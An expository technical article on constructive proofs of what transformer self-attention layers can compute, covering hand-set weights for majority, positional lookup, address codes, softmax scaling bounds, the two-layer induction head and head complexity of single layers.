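# Constructive proofs of what stacked self-attention layers can compute, and the limits of hand-set weights

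## Self-attention layers and what a constructive proof claims

A transformer is the kind of neural network behind nearly all large language models. It turns text into lists of numbers and passes them through a stack of layers. The layers contain other numbers, called weights, that determine what the network computes. Normally, a training algorithm sets the weights by adjusting them little by little until the network's output fits a body of data. In a constructive proof, a person instead picks a function, writes down every weight by hand, and checks that the resulting network gives the right answer on every input. A function is expressible in an architecture if some setting of the architecture's weights computes it.

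Complexity theorists use constructions, alongside impossibility proofs, to compare the computational power of transformers with that of older models such as Boolean circuits. Designers use them to choose architectures. *Olmo Hybrid* (2026), for example, follows the guiding principle that a network should be as expressive as possible while remaining trainable and scalable. Researchers in interpretability, the study of what trained networks do internally, use constructions as idealized circuits to compare with real ones. Yang, Watson and colleagues (2025) had this use in mind when they collected the standard weight settings in *The Transformer Cookbook*.

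### One layer, term by term

Text enters the network as a sequence of tokens, which are words, pieces of words or, in most proofs, single symbols such as 0 and 1. An embedding table gives each token a vector of $d$ numbers, where $d$ is the network's width. Since this vector is the same wherever the token appears, the network adds a position code, a second vector that depends only on the position. The sum is the starting vector $x_i$ at position $i$.

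Each layer then adds its output to the vector at each position, and the running total is called the residual stream. Constructions rely heavily on this addition. An author can keep some coordinates at zero until a layer writes its result there. Yang and colleagues compare the outcome to a straight-line program, in which each variable gets its value once and all later lines can use it.

A layer has two parts. The self-attention sublayer moves information between positions. At each position it multiplies the vector by three matrices to get a query $q_i = W_Q x_i$, a key $k_i = W_K x_i$ and a value $v_i = W_V x_i$. The score of position $j$ for position $i$ is the inner product $q_i \cdot k_j$ divided by $\sqrt{d_{\text{key}}}$, where $d_{\text{key}}$ is the length of the query and key vectors. The division comes from *Attention Is All You Need* (2017), which introduced the transformer. Without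 the division, dot-product attention did worse than a rival method when keys were long. A weighting function turns the scores into weights $\alpha_{ij}$, and position $i$ receives the weighted sum of the values. This whole computation is called a head. A layer runs $H$ heads in parallel, each with its own matrices, and sums their results.

The feed-forward sublayer then treats each position separately. It multiplies by a matrix, adds a constant vector, replaces negative entries with zero (the ReLU function), and multiplies by a second matrix. Put together, and in the form that Kolaitis and Sengupta (2026), in *On the Expressive Power of Transformers*, give it, one layer computes

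$$u_i = x_i + \sum_{h=1}^{H} W_O^{h} \sum_{j=1}^{n} \alpha_{ij}^{h}\, W_V^{h} x_j, \qquad x_i' = u_i + W_2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(W_1 u_i + b_1) + b_2 .$$

Here $W_O^h$ maps each head's output back to width $d$, and $x_i'$ is the input to the next layer. After the last layer, a classifier takes the vector at the final position, adds a constant to a weighted sum of its entries, and accepts if the result is positive. Models that generate text also apply a mask, which lets position $i$ attend only to positions $j \le i$. The final position can still attend to every position.

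The formula leaves out layer normalization, which subtracts from a vector the mean of its entries, divides by $\sqrt{\sigma^2 + \varepsilon}$, and then applies a trained scale and shift. Here $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the entries and $\varepsilon$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. The original transformer normalized the output of each sublayer, while most current models normalize the input. Many proofs omit normalization. Others store every number next to its negative, so that the mean is zero and normalization can only rescale the vector. A few need normalization and set $\varepsilon = 0$, because dividing by a very small standard deviation can make a tiny difference large.

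### Softmax, hard and linear attention

The three kinds of attention differ in how they turn scores into weights. Softmax attention uses exponentials:

$$\alpha_{ij} = \frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{\sum_{k} e^{s_{ik}}} .$$

Softmax attention gives every position some weight, and the weights sum to one. Hard attention puts all the weight on the position with the top score. If several positions tie for the top score, "unique" hard attention picks the leftmost or rightmost of them, and "average" hard attention splits the weight evenly. Linear attention uses the raw scores as weights. For scores of 2, 1 and 0, softmax gives weights of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, hard attention gives 1, 0 and 0, and linear attention gives 2, 1 and 0.

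Dropping the exponential makes a regrouping possible. With a mask, and leaving aside the scaling,

$$\sum_{j \le i} (q_i \cdot k_j)\, v_j = \Big(\sum_{j \le i} v_j k_j^{\top}\Big) q_i ,$$

and the matrix in brackets has the same size however long the text is. The network can update it with one addition per token instead of storing every past key and value. The price is that it can no longer retrieve past tokens individually.

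Real models use softmax and, increasingly, relatives of linear attention. Hard attention is used almost entirely in proofs, where it is convenient because a head can copy exactly from a single position. *The Evolution of Attention in Large Language Models* (Tan, Shen and colleagues, 2026) covers 59 documented model releases and shows that softmax attention, in a version that shares keys and values between heads, is still in wide use. Of the 27 classifiable releases from 2026, 17 were hybrids. Some only alternate local and global softmax attention, while others mix softmax layers with linear-type layers. Kimi K3, a 2.8-trillion-parameter model that Kimi (2026) introduced in July, is one of the latter. SemiAnalysis lists 69 layers of Kimi Delta Attention, which *Kimi Linear* (Zhang, You and colleagues, 2025) presented as a linear attention module, and 24 layers of full attention.

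Modern linear-type layers edit their stored matrix as well as adding to it, so a theorem about plain linear attention does not automatically apply to them. Kimi K3 also replaces the uniform sum across depth with selective retrieval from earlier layers, so its residual stream is not quite the one in the formula above. In hybrids, softmax layers seem to perform the lookup while linear layers help build the query (*Who Asks, Who Answers*, 2026).

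### A head that decides majority

The majority function is 1 if a bit string has more ones than zeros. One layer with one head and no positional encodings can compute it.

Take the string 10110 and a network of width two. The embedding of the bit 1 is $(1, 0)$ and that of the bit 0 is $(0, 0)$, so the first coordinate holds the bit and the second is blank. Set the query and key matrices to zero. All queries and keys are then zero, all scores are zero, and softmax gives each position the weight $e^0 / 5e^0 = 1/5$. Let the value matrix copy the first coordinate into the second, and let $W_O$ be the identity:

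$$W_V = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 \\ 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad \text{head output} = \tfrac{1}{5}\big[(0,1) + (0,0) + (0,1) + (0,1) + (0,0)\big] = (0,\ 0.6).$$

The last bit is 0, so the residual stream at the last position goes from $(0, 0)$ to $(0, 0.6)$. The feed-forward weights are all zero, so that sublayer adds nothing. The classifier subtracts one half from the second coordinate, which gives 0.1. This is positive, so the network accepts. Changing the third bit gives 10010, which lowers the average to 0.4 and the result to −0.1, so the network rejects.

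The argument doesn't depend on the number five. A string of length $n$ with $k$ ones gives $k/n - 1/2$, which is positive exactly when $k > n/2$, so the same few weights decide majority at every length. This completes the proof. The construction also works with layer normalization if the embedding codes the bits as $+1$ and $-1$ and stores each number beside its negative. The threshold is then zero, and layer normalization only rescales the numbers, which doesn't change their signs.

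The proof assumes that precision, the number of bits the network keeps for each number, grows like $\log n$. At odd lengths, the closest cases lie only $1/(2n)$ from the threshold, which is 0.1 for five bits of input and about 0.0005 for 1,001. With fixed precision, $1/n$ eventually rounds to zero. No choice of weights avoids this limit because, as Kolaitis and Sengupta recount, softmax transformers with constant precision recognize only languages in the class AC⁰ (constant-depth, polynomial-size circuits of AND, OR and NOT gates), and majority is provably outside that class.

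Whether a set of weights counts as computing a function also depends on the standard of success. In *Understanding the Parameter Space Geometry of Transformers Encoding Boolean Functions*, Kövér, Butoi and colleagues (2026) require the output to clear the threshold by a fixed margin at all input lengths. They prove that no weights meet this standard for majority, or for any other function that stays non-constant as inputs grow, when the layer normalization has $\varepsilon > 0$.

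Whether something is "expressible" thus depends on a list of assumptions. *What Formal Languages Can Transformers Express?* (Strobl, Merrill and colleagues, 2023) surveys the field largely to sort out results that seem to contradict each other but in fact assume different things. Without restrictions the notion is empty because, as *Why Code, Why Now* (2026) observes, the class of all functions contains a correct classifier for every language, even an undecidable one. Position codes can cause the same problem, since a code that may depend on input length in any way could contain the answer. Yang and colleagues recommend requiring that weights and codes be easy to compute.

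### Four claims that sound alike

"Transformers can compute $f$" may mean any of the following, or may slide from one to another in the course of a paragraph.

1. **Existence:** some weights compute $f$.
2. **Prevalence:** almost all weight settings have a certain property, where "almost all" means that the exceptions fill zero volume in the space of weights.
3. **Training:** a training procedure arrives at weights that compute $f$.
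4. **Mechanism:** a given trained model computes $f$ by the steps of the construction.

A construction proves existence, and on its own it proves nothing else on the list.

The majority network illustrates the difference between showing that suitable weights exist and showing that they are common. If all its weights except the threshold are fixed, any threshold from 0.4 up to, but not including, 0.6 works at length five. At odd length $n$, the range of working thresholds has width $1/n$, and only exactly one half works at all lengths, so a correct construction can be an isolated point. Other solutions may tolerate more error, and Kövér and colleagues conjecture that, with $\varepsilon = 0$, the weights that compute majority have positive volume. They prove that almost every weight setting fails on parity, the question of whether a string has an odd or even number of ones, although weights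 for parity exist. Once inputs are long enough, almost every transformer in their setting has many strings on which no single bit flip changes the output, and parity has no such strings. Extending a result from one weight setting to almost all settings takes a further argument, such as the one from separation rank, which measures how strongly a function ties two halves of its input together.

An existence proof does not show whether training, which starts from random weights and adjusts them to fit the data, will find the constructed weights. *Differentiable Horn Programs* (2026), which constructs weights for networks that apply logical rules rather than for standard transformers, states that its theorem does not show that gradient descent, the usual training method, reaches those weights. In its experiments, gradient descent ended up far from them. Some constructions are incompatible with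 standard gradient methods. *Parity, Sensitivity, and Transformers* (2026) points to a parity construction that relies on hard attention and on $\varepsilon = 0$, neither of which these methods can use.

The share of weight settings that compute a function does not determine whether training will succeed either. Almost every weight setting also fails to return the first bit of a string when the input is long enough, yet Kövér and colleagues trained transformers that learned this function reliably at moderate lengths. For other functions, training fails even though suitable weights exist.

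Even if training succeeds and the model decides majority perfectly, it need not work like the network above. Its attention head could instead have a query that reads an added coordinate, always equal to 1, and a key that reads the bit multiplied by $\log 2$. Each 1 then gets twice the weight of each 0, so the average becomes $2k/(n+k)$, which exceeds $2/3$ exactly when $k > n/2$. For 10110 the average is 0.75, and with two ones out of five it is about 0.57. A head that gives ones double weight, with a threshold of two thirds, therefore computes the same function as a head that weights everything equally, with a threshold of one half. Because their answers are identical, only measurements inside the trained model can distinguish them.

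Impossibility results are stronger in this respect. A proof that $f$ is not expressible shows that every weight setting fails, including any that training could produce. No data set or optimizer will therefore yield a constant-precision softmax classifier, of the kind Kolaitis and Sengupta describe, that decides majority at all lengths. Similarly, Michael Hahn proved in 2020 that transformers with unique hard attention and a constant number of layers cannot compute parity, so they cannot be trained to compute it either.

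Such theorems also have limits. Hahn's result covers hard attention but not softmax models. Most of these bounds concern unlimited input length, so a model they cover may still be right on every string it is given in practice. Some are conditional in effect. Softmax transformers with about $\log n$ bits of precision stay within TC⁰, which is AC⁰ with majority gates added, but according to Kolaitis and Sengupta, it is an open question whether TC⁰ contains everything computable in polynomial time.

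## Attention as a lookup over chosen coordinates

The majority head averaged over all positions because its query and key matrices were zero. Most algorithms need a head that fetches one item from one position, such as the bit at position 17, and ignores the rest. Constructions do this with the inner product inside the attention score. An author decides what the head matches on by choosing which entries of the two vectors enter that product.

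### Copying out coordinates

The author starts by dividing the residual stream into coordinate blocks, fixed groups of entries that each hold one piece of data. Suppose the vector at position $i$ is $x_i = (a_i, b_i, c_i, 0, 1)$. Block $a_i$ describes what to look for, $b_i$ is the address of the position, $c_i$ is its content, the fourth block is blank, and the last entry is always 1. Now take matrices made only of identity and zero blocks:

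$$W_Q = (I\;\,0\;\,0\;\,0\;\,0), \qquad W_K = (0\;\,I\;\,0\;\,0\;\,0), \qquad W_V = (0\;\,0\;\,I\;\,0\;\,0).$$

Multiplying by $W_Q$ copies out $a_i$ and drops everything else, and $W_K$ does the same for $b_j$. The score is therefore $q_i \cdot k_j = a_i \cdot b_j$, and other data in the residual stream, however large, has no effect on it. The output matrix $W_O$ writes the retrieved content into the blank block.

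Yang and colleagues state the general rule in the *Cookbook* as a "routing lemma". If $R$ is any linear rearrangement of the vector, then $W_Q R$ is another query matrix, so an author can reorder, duplicate or blank out coordinates without an extra operation. Most proofs use this rule without mentioning it.

*Concise One-Layer Transformers Can Perform Dictionary Lookup* (Hampe, Strobl and colleagues, 2025) describes a network with one head, width four and no position code. Its input is a list of key/value pairs followed by a target key, and its output should be the value paired with that key. Each pair occupies one position, with two numbers for the key and two for the value. The last position holds the target key and two zeros. $W_Q$ and $W_K$ both copy the first two numbers, while $W_V$ copies the last two and doubles them. The target key matches two positions, the right entry and itself,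 and average hard attention gives each a weight of one half. Since the last position contributes only zeros, the head would return half the correct value without the doubling.

The constant entry has two uses. If the query and the key both copy only the 1, all scores are equal and the head averages, as it does with zero matrices. If the query copies the 1 and the key copies some number $b_j$, the score is $b_j$ for every reading position $i$, which biases the head toward positions with larger $b_j$. A bias that depends only on $i$ has no effect on the attention weights, because adding the same number to all scores multiplies the numerator and the denominator of the softmax by the same factor.

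### Looking up a position

Suppose the position code contains $i$ and $i^2$. Let the query be $(2i, -1)$ and the key $(j, j^2)$. Then

$$q_i \cdot k_j = 2ij - j^2 = i^2 - (i-j)^2 .$$

The term $i^2$ is the same for all $j$, so it drops out of the softmax, and the score acts as a penalty equal to the squared distance between $i$ and $j$. The score is highest at $j = i$ and exactly 1 lower at the two neighboring positions. This gap between the best score and the next best is called the margin. Yang and colleagues attribute the technique to a 2024 work by Barceló and colleagues.

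For $i = 3$ and $n = 5$, the scores are 5, 8, 9, 8 and 5. Hard attention puts all the weight on position 3, while softmax puts only about 0.56 there, about 0.21 on each neighbor and 0.01 on each end. Multiplying the query matrix by a large enough constant, the scale, concentrates the softmax weight on position 3. (The scale can also absorb the division by $\sqrt{d_{\text{key}}}$.) At scale 5, the scores are 25, 40, 45, 40 and 25, and position 3 gets about 0.987 of the weight. At scale 10, it gets about 0.9999.

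A head that finds its own position is of little use, since the residual stream already holds whatever is there. Replacing $i$ in the query with a pointer $p_i$, which gives $(2p_i, -1)$, lets the head read other positions. For the previous position, the pointer is $p_i = i - 1$, which the query matrix can form from the coordinates $i$ and 1. The pointer can also come from an earlier layer's computation. Yang, Chiang and colleagues (2024), in *Simulating Hard Attention Using Soft Attention*, use this to turn averages into counts. A uniform head at position $i$ can compute only the fraction $k/i$ of ones so far, not the number $k$. With the query $(k/i,\, 1/i)$ and the key $(2j, -j^2)$, the score is $(2kj - j^2)/i$, which peaks at $j = k$. If the value at position $j$ is the number $j$, the head returns the count. (They handle a count of zero separately.) Dividing the whole query by $i$ doesn't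 move the peak, but it reduces the margin from 1 to $1/i$, so the scale has to grow to compensate.

### How much scale the softmax needs

Let $\gamma$ be the margin and $\beta$ the scale. Each wrong position gets at most $e^{-\beta\gamma}$ times the weight of the target, and there are $n-1$ of them, so the stray weight is at most $(n-1)e^{-\beta\gamma}$. If no value exceeds $v_{\max}$ in size, each unit of stray weight shifts the output by at most $2v_{\max}$. Hence

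$$|\text{softmax output} - \text{hard-attention output}| \;\le\; 2(n-1)\,e^{-\beta\gamma}\, v_{\max} .$$

The length $n$ appears in this bound only as a factor multiplying the exponential, so a scale that grows like $\log n$ is enough when the margin $\gamma$ is fixed. For values of 0 and 1, the *Cookbook* sets the scale to $\log(8n)/\gamma$, which keeps the error within 1/4, and a feed-forward sublayer then rounds the error away. With margin 1, the scale is about 9 for a thousand positions and about 16 for a million.

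The quadratic key does better still because its scores keep falling with distance from the peak, so distant positions contribute almost nothing, however many there are. *Simulating Hard Attention* proves that if the (already scaled) scores drop by at least $\gamma$ with each step away from the target, the error is at most $4e^{-\gamma}v_{\max}$, which does not depend on the sequence length $n$. The proof sums a geometric series on each side of the peak. A scale of 3 then gives an error below $0.2v_{\max}$ at every length. The paper also proves a bound of $\tfrac{3}{2}e^{-\gamma}$ for $\gamma \ge 1$ when the values are the positions themselves, which grow without limit.

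The code contains $j^2$ and is therefore unbounded. A lookup that works at all lengths needs this or some other departure from the assumptions of a lemma in Hahn's 2020 paper. The lemma covers softmax transformers with fixed weights, bounded position codes and position-wise operations that can magnify a difference only by a limited factor. It shows that changing one input symbol moves any output of such a network by no more than order $1/n$, whereas a lookup has to move its output by a fixed amount when the one relevant symbol changes. The known ways to avoid this limit are to let the codes grow, to let the scale grow with $n$, to use layer normalization with $\varepsilon = 0$, or to round. Chiang and Cholak in 2022 and Nakanishi in 2025 found that a scale that grows like $\log n$ can also improve length generalization, a trained model's ability to handle inputs longer than any seen in training.

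If a construction's margin shrinks with length, the scale must grow much faster than $\log n$. For a whole network with margin $1/n^k$ and starting vectors of at most polynomial size, Yang and colleagues show that a scale of order $n^k \log n$ lets softmax imitate average hard attention. Published constructions generally have small $k$. The result helps readers tell whether a hard-attention proof also applies to softmax, although the hidden constant grows exponentially with the number of layers.

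### Other address codes

The pair $(j, j^2)$ is one way to encode an address. Any code works if the inner product of a query and a key is largest when their addresses match. Common codes differ in how many entries they use, how wide a margin they leave and how large their numbers get. The table gives unscaled margins for $N$ addresses.

| Address code | Entries | Margin | Largest entry |
|---|---|---|---|
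| One-hot | $N$ | 1 | 1 |
| One point on a circle | 2 | about $20/N^2$ | 1 |
| Random signs, overlaps at most 1/4 | order $\log N$ | at least 3/4 | below 1 |
| Layer-norm hash | 4 | order $1/N^4$ | about 1.4 |
| Quadratic | 2 | 1 | $N^2$ |

A one-hot vector encodes an address as a single 1 at the corresponding position and zeros elsewhere. Two such vectors have inner product 1 if they are equal and 0 if not. This code is the easiest to reason about, but it is impractical for long inputs because the network must be at least as wide as the text is long.

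Codes with a fixed number of bounded entries must crowd together as the number of codes $N$ grows, and nearly identical keys give nearly identical scores. The circle code, for example, writes address $j$ as $(\cos\theta_j, \sin\theta_j)$ with $\theta_j = 2\pi j/N$. The inner product of two codes is the cosine of the angle between them, so the margin is $1 - \cos(2\pi/N)$. For 1,000 addresses, Hampe and colleagues report a margin of 0.000010 in the scaled scores. They then added a second circle and searched for the best speed at which to go around it. The best speed they found, 88 turns for each turn of the first circle, raises the margin to 0.007698. Adjacent addresses are now far apart on the second circle, and the closest rival is 23 steps away. By the bound above, keeping the stray weight under one eighth in a dictionary of 100 entries requires a scale of roughly 670,000 with one circle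 and 870 with two.

The margin seems to matter in training too. Hampe and colleagues trained one-circle networks of width four, and accuracy stayed near chance even when training started from the constructed weights. Two-circle networks of width eight that also started from constructed weights ended at 99.9 percent accuracy.

With circle codes, looking a fixed number of places back amounts to a rotation. Moving back $s$ positions turns every code by the same angle, so a fixed rotation matrix inside $W_Q$ makes each position look $s$ places back:

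$$\begin{pmatrix} \cos\theta_{i-s} \\ \sin\theta_{i-s} \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} \cos\theta_s & \sin\theta_s \\ -\sin\theta_s & \cos\theta_s \end{pmatrix} \begin{pmatrix} \cos\theta_i \\ \sin\theta_i \end{pmatrix}.$$

The original transformer's sinusoidal position codes consist of such sine and cosine pairs at many frequencies, so the same method works with one rotation per pair.

The layer-norm hash solves the narrower problem of encoding $x$ when a network can compute only $x/i$ and $1/i$, as happens with averages. It applies layer normalization with $\varepsilon = 0$ to $(x, 1, -x, -1)$, which keeps the vector's direction and discards its length, so dividing every entry by $i$ gives the same code. Merrill and Sabharwal used it to read back what a simulated Turing machine had last written in a given cell of its tape. The hash is a tool for hard attention because the matching position's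 score may exceed the others by only a tiny margin.

Random vectors are the usual compromise. Each has length $m$ and entries of $\pm 1/\sqrt{m}$ chosen by coin flips. Its inner product with itself is 1, while its inner product with another such vector is usually small because the random signs mostly cancel. The number of vectors that fit with all overlaps below a fixed limit grows exponentially in $m$, so $N$ addresses need a length of only order $\log N$, but the constants are large. With overlaps of at most 1/4 and a failure probability of $1/N$, the *Cookbook*'s formula gives a length of about 1,460 for a thousand addresses, which is longer than one-hot vectors would need, and about 2,790 for a million.

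Bhattamishra, Hahn and colleagues (2024), in *Separations in the Representational Capabilities of Transformers and Recurrent Architectures*, build a complete softmax lookup from nearly orthogonal vectors. The input is $N$ symbols followed by a number $p$, and the network must return the $p$-th symbol. One layer of width $O(\log N)$ does it. Matching codes have an inner product of at least 3/4 and other pairs at most 1/4, so at scale $\eta$ the target's weight is at least

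$$\frac{e^{3\eta/4}}{e^{3\eta/4} + N e^{\eta/4}} = \frac{1}{1 + N e^{-\eta/2}},$$

which reaches 3/4 once $\eta \ge 2\log(3N)$, about 16 for a thousand symbols. The feed-forward sublayer then recovers the symbol from the blurred average. The same paper proves that a recurrent network, which reads the text once and keeps only a fixed-size state, needs at least $N$ bits of state for this task. Causal linear attention falls under that bound too, which puts a number on the earlier remark that it cannot retrieve past tokens individually.

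The weights can also store addresses. Adler (2025), in *A Capacity-Based Rationale for Multi-Head Attention*, gives each of $m$ items a random vector of $\pm 1$ entries as a signature. An item's key is its own signature, and its query is the signature of the item it should attend to. The score is $d_{\text{key}}$ for the right item and of order $\sqrt{d_{\text{key}}}$ for the others. With one-hot embeddings, one head with keys of length order $\log m$ can therefore store any one-to-one mapping from items to the items they attend to.

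### Any sparse pattern, in logarithmic width

A head that reads one position per query is the simplest sparse attention pattern. Likhosherstov, Choromanski and Weller (2021), in *On the Expressive Power of Self-Attention Matrices*, asked how wide a head must be to produce any sparse pattern at all. Their target is an $L \times L$ table of attention weights with at most $k$ nonzero entries in each row and column, where nonzero entries in the same row differ by a factor of at most $\gamma$ (here a ratio, not a margin). They prove that one fixed pair of matrices $W_Q$ and $W_K$ can approximate every such table, depending on the input, if the head's width is at least

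$$\frac{32\,k^2 M^2}{\epsilon_2^2}\,\log\!\big(2L^2(L-1)\big), \qquad \text{where } M \text{ is the larger of } 1 \text{ and } \epsilon_2 + \log\frac{\gamma}{\epsilon_1}.$$

Entries that should be zero are less than $\epsilon_1$ times as large as the nonzero entries in their row, and ratios between nonzero entries are correct to within a factor of $e^{\epsilon_2}$. For fixed tolerances, the width grows like $\log L$.

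The fixed matrices again act as selectors, matching the first half of the vector at one position with the second half of the vector at another. The inputs contain all the information about the pattern. To construct them, Likhosherstov and colleagues take logarithms of the desired weights, add a constant to the nonzero entries, factor the resulting table into two $L \times L$ matrices, and compress both with the same random projection. A successful projection nearly preserves inner products, so the scores are nearly correct. Each draw succeeds with probability at least about $1/L$, so repeated draws will eventually produce one that works. The result also holds with a causal mask.

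The required width can be large even though it grows logarithmically with length. With one target per row, $\epsilon_1 = 0.1$ and $\epsilon_2 = 1.41$, the formula gives a width of about 5,500 for a length of 3,072 and 9,350 for a length of a million. The theorem also assumes that someone who knows the pattern supplies the inputs. In a working network, earlier layers would have to compute those inputs from the text, and a full construction has to show how.

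### Recipes for common heads

The *Cookbook* collects several small heads that larger constructions use as parts.

To mark the first position, a network can give each position $i$ the code $(-1)^i$, average the codes uniformly over positions up to $i$, and flip the sign. Position 1 gets 1. Later positions get at most 1/3 because they average an alternating string of −1 and 1. A feed-forward sublayer can then send everything up to 1/3 to zero and keep the 1. Averaging this marker in the next layer gives $1/i$ at every position $i$, so the network can obtain $1/i$ without having it in the position code.

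A layer can look up the predecessor of position $i$ using the quadratic key with pointer $i-1$, but the alternating code is enough. One head scores even positions higher, a second scores odd positions higher, and both break ties in favor of the rightmost position. The first head retrieves position $i-1$ when $i$ is odd, because $i-1$ is then the last even position the mask allows, and the second head does the same when $i$ is even. The feed-forward sublayer checks the parity of $i$, keeps the correct head's result, and sets the output at position 1 to zero because that position has no predecessor. If the mask also hides position $i$ itself, a single head that attends to the rightmost visible position is enough.

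When several positions share the top score, average hard attention and softmax blend their values. Adding a small term to the score breaks the tie. A term that rises with $j$, such as $j/n$ or $-1/j$, favors the rightmost position, and its negative favors the leftmost. The term must be scaled down enough that a losing position can never overtake a winning one. Under softmax, the term also sets the margin between the tied positions. Neighboring values of $j/n$ differ by only $1/n$, so the scores must be scaled up in proportion to $n$. With $-1/j$ the scale has to grow like $n^2$, but the term does not depend on the input length.

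A stack of $H$ layers with one head each can replace one layer with $H$ heads. Each head reads the original blocks of coordinates and writes to its own block. The residual stream keeps the original blocks intact, so every head reads the same data, and a final sum of the heads' outputs gives the same result as the multi-head layer. This takes $H$ layers instead of one, so it doesn't help in a proof where the number of layers matters.

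### The two-layer induction head

An induction head finds the previous copy of the current token and returns the token that followed it. *Transformers, parallel computation, and logarithmic depth* (2024) gives the example baebcabebdea. The last letter is a, and the previous a was followed by b, so the correct output is b. Interpretability researchers found such heads in trained language models, and the construction works the same way. *Birth of a Transformer* (2023) describes a previous-token head in the first layer that copies each token one place to the right, and a head in the second layer that matches the current token against these copies.

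Take the alphabet A, B, C and six blocks: the token $t$ as a one-hot vector, a blank block $p$ for the predecessor, a blank block $r$ for the result, the constant 1, and the position numbers $i$ and $i^2$. The width is 12. A start symbol with an empty token block sits at position 0. With columns in the order $(t, p, r, 1, i, i^2)$, the first layer has

$$W_Q = \begin{pmatrix} 0&0&0&-2&2&0 \\ 0&0&0&-1&0&0 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad W_K = \begin{pmatrix} 0&0&0&0&1&0 \\ 0&0&0&0&0&1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

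The query at position $i$ is $(2(i-1), -1)$ and the key at position $j$ is $(j, j^2)$, so each position attends to the one before it. $W_V$ copies the token block, and $W_O$ writes it into $p$. After this layer, every position holds its own token and the token before it.

The second layer compares the current token with the stored predecessors:

$$W_Q = \begin{pmatrix} I&0&0&0&0&0 \\ 0&0&0&1&0&0 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad W_K = \begin{pmatrix} 0&I&0&0&0&0 \\ 0&0&0&0&\tfrac{1}{2n}&0 \end{pmatrix}.$$

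The score is $t_i \cdot p_j + j/(2n)$, where the dot product is 1 for a match and 0 otherwise, and the second term is a tie-breaker of at most 1/2. $W_V$ again copies the token, and $W_O$ writes it into $r$. All feed-forward weights are zero in both layers.

On the string ABACA, the last A should return C because the previous A, at position 3, is followed by C. The table shows what the second head computes at position 5.

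| Position $j$ | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token $t_j$ | A | B | A | C | A |
| Predecessor $p_j$ | none | A | B | A | C |
| Match with A | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Score with tie-breaker | 0.1 | 1.2 | 0.3 | 1.4 | 0.5 |

Positions 2 and 4 both come after an A. The tie-breaker favors position 4, and the head returns its token, C. If the predecessors are exact, softmax at scale 30 puts about 0.9975 of the weight there. When the current token has no earlier copy, every match is 0, the tie-breaker selects the current position, and the head returns the current token, which is the convention in the *Cookbook*. (With softmax in the first layer, the block $p$ holds a slightly blurred copy of the predecessor, an error that longer constructions have to remove by rounding.)

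The reserved blocks make the proof easy to read, but the mechanism works without them. If an orthogonal matrix $R$ rotates every residual vector and $W_Q$ becomes $W_Q R^{\top}$, the queries are unchanged because $(W_Q R^{\top})(R x) = W_Q x$. With the other matrices changed to match, the attention scores also stay the same and the rotated network computes the same function, although its individual coordinates no longer have separate meanings. *Rethinking Associative Memory Mechanism in Induction Head* (2024) gives a version of the construction that suits this case, with matrices that are sums of outer products $u v^{\top}$. Each product maps $v$ to $u$ and maps vectors almost orthogonal to $v$ close to zero. For example, with relative position codes, the first-layer key matrix is the sum of the outer products of token embeddings with the code for "one place back".

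The same plan extends to longer matches. An induction head of order $k$ matches the last $k$ tokens instead of only the last one. Earlier work had suggested that shallow networks need a number of heads proportional to $k$, or a third layer. *What One Cannot, Two Can* (2025) proves that two layers are enough for every $k$.

A single layer can solve the induction heads task only if it is very large. In *One-layer transformers fail to solve the induction heads task*, Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky (2024) prove that a single layer's number of heads times its width times its precision must grow at least in proportion to $n$, while two layers need only a constant number of heads, constant width and $O(\log n)$ bits of precision. The dictionary task also becomes harder for one layer when keys and values are in separate positions. A single layer of width four was enough when each key shared a position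 with its value. When Hampe and colleagues put them in neighboring positions, two layers of width seven were enough, but for one layer the same product had to be at least $\tfrac{1}{3}N\log N$ for a vocabulary of $N$ tokens. In ABACA, for example, the vector that holds the C at position 4 has no information about the A before it until a first layer copies that information there.

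## What a single layer can compute, and how many heads it needs

A single layer is poor at chaining lookups, but it can run many heads side by side and add their results. In *Formally Verified Autoresearch for Analyzing the Expressivity of Multi-Head Attention*, Viswanathan, Dimitrov and colleagues (2026) worked out what the extra heads add for inputs made of bits. They define the head complexity of a function as the smallest number of heads one attention layer needs to compute it. Their layer has no feed-forward sublayer or layer normalization, and its width and precision are unlimited. The input is $n$ bits followed by a fixed query token, and a linear classifier reads the result at that token's position.

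The project began with an observation about a one-layer transformer that had learned modular addition. A linear classifier could barely recover parity from the output of any single head, but it recovered it almost perfectly from all the heads combined. It was unclear whether training had happened to spread the computation across heads or whether a single head could never have done it.

### One head is a ratio

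Let $e_0$ and $e_1$ be the embeddings of the two bits and $p_i$ the position code. The vector at position $i$ is $e_0 + p_i + x_i(e_1 - e_0)$, where $x_i$ is the bit. The query token never changes, so its query vector is the same for all inputs. The score of position $i$ is therefore linear in $x_i$, and so is the number that the classifier extracts from the value at $i$:

$$\text{score}_i = \kappa_i + a x_i, \qquad \text{value}_i = m_i + \beta x_i .$$

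The slopes $a$ and $\beta$ have no index because switching any bit from 0 to 1 adds the same vector $e_1 - e_0$. Exponentiating the score gives the attention weight before normalization. With $\rho_i = e^{\kappa_i}$ and $\alpha = e^{a}$, it is

$$e^{\kappa_i + a x_i} = \rho_i\, \alpha^{x_i} = \rho_i\big(1 + (\alpha - 1)x_i\big).$$

The last step works only because $x_i$ is 0 or 1. For the same reason $x_i^2 = x_i$, so the product of weight and value is also a constant plus a multiple of $x_i$. Summing over positions, and adding the query token's own constant terms, makes the head a ratio of two affine functions (a constant plus a weighted sum of the bits). The whole layer is a constant plus $H$ such ratios:

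$$S(x) = c + \sum_{h=1}^{H} \frac{A_h \cdot x + b_h}{C_h \cdot x + d_h},$$

and the network accepts when $S(x) > 0$. The denominators are sums of exponentials, so they are always positive.

A head can produce only some ratios. The entries of $C_h$ are $\rho_i(\alpha - 1)$, so they are all positive, all negative or all zero, and if they are all zero, the entries of $A_h$ must share a sign in the same way. Any collection of $H$ ratios that meets these conditions comes from some $H$-head layer, which Viswanathan and colleagues build by reserving separate coordinates for each head. The head complexity of a function is therefore the smallest number of ratios that give the right signs.

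One head can compute exactly the linear threshold functions, such as AND, OR and majority, which compare a weighted sum of the bits with a fixed number. It can compute no others because, if $N$ is the numerator and $D$ the denominator, $c + N/D$ has the same sign as $cD + N$, which is affine. Dividing the required affine function by one plus the number of ones gives a permitted ratio, so one head can compute every linear threshold function.

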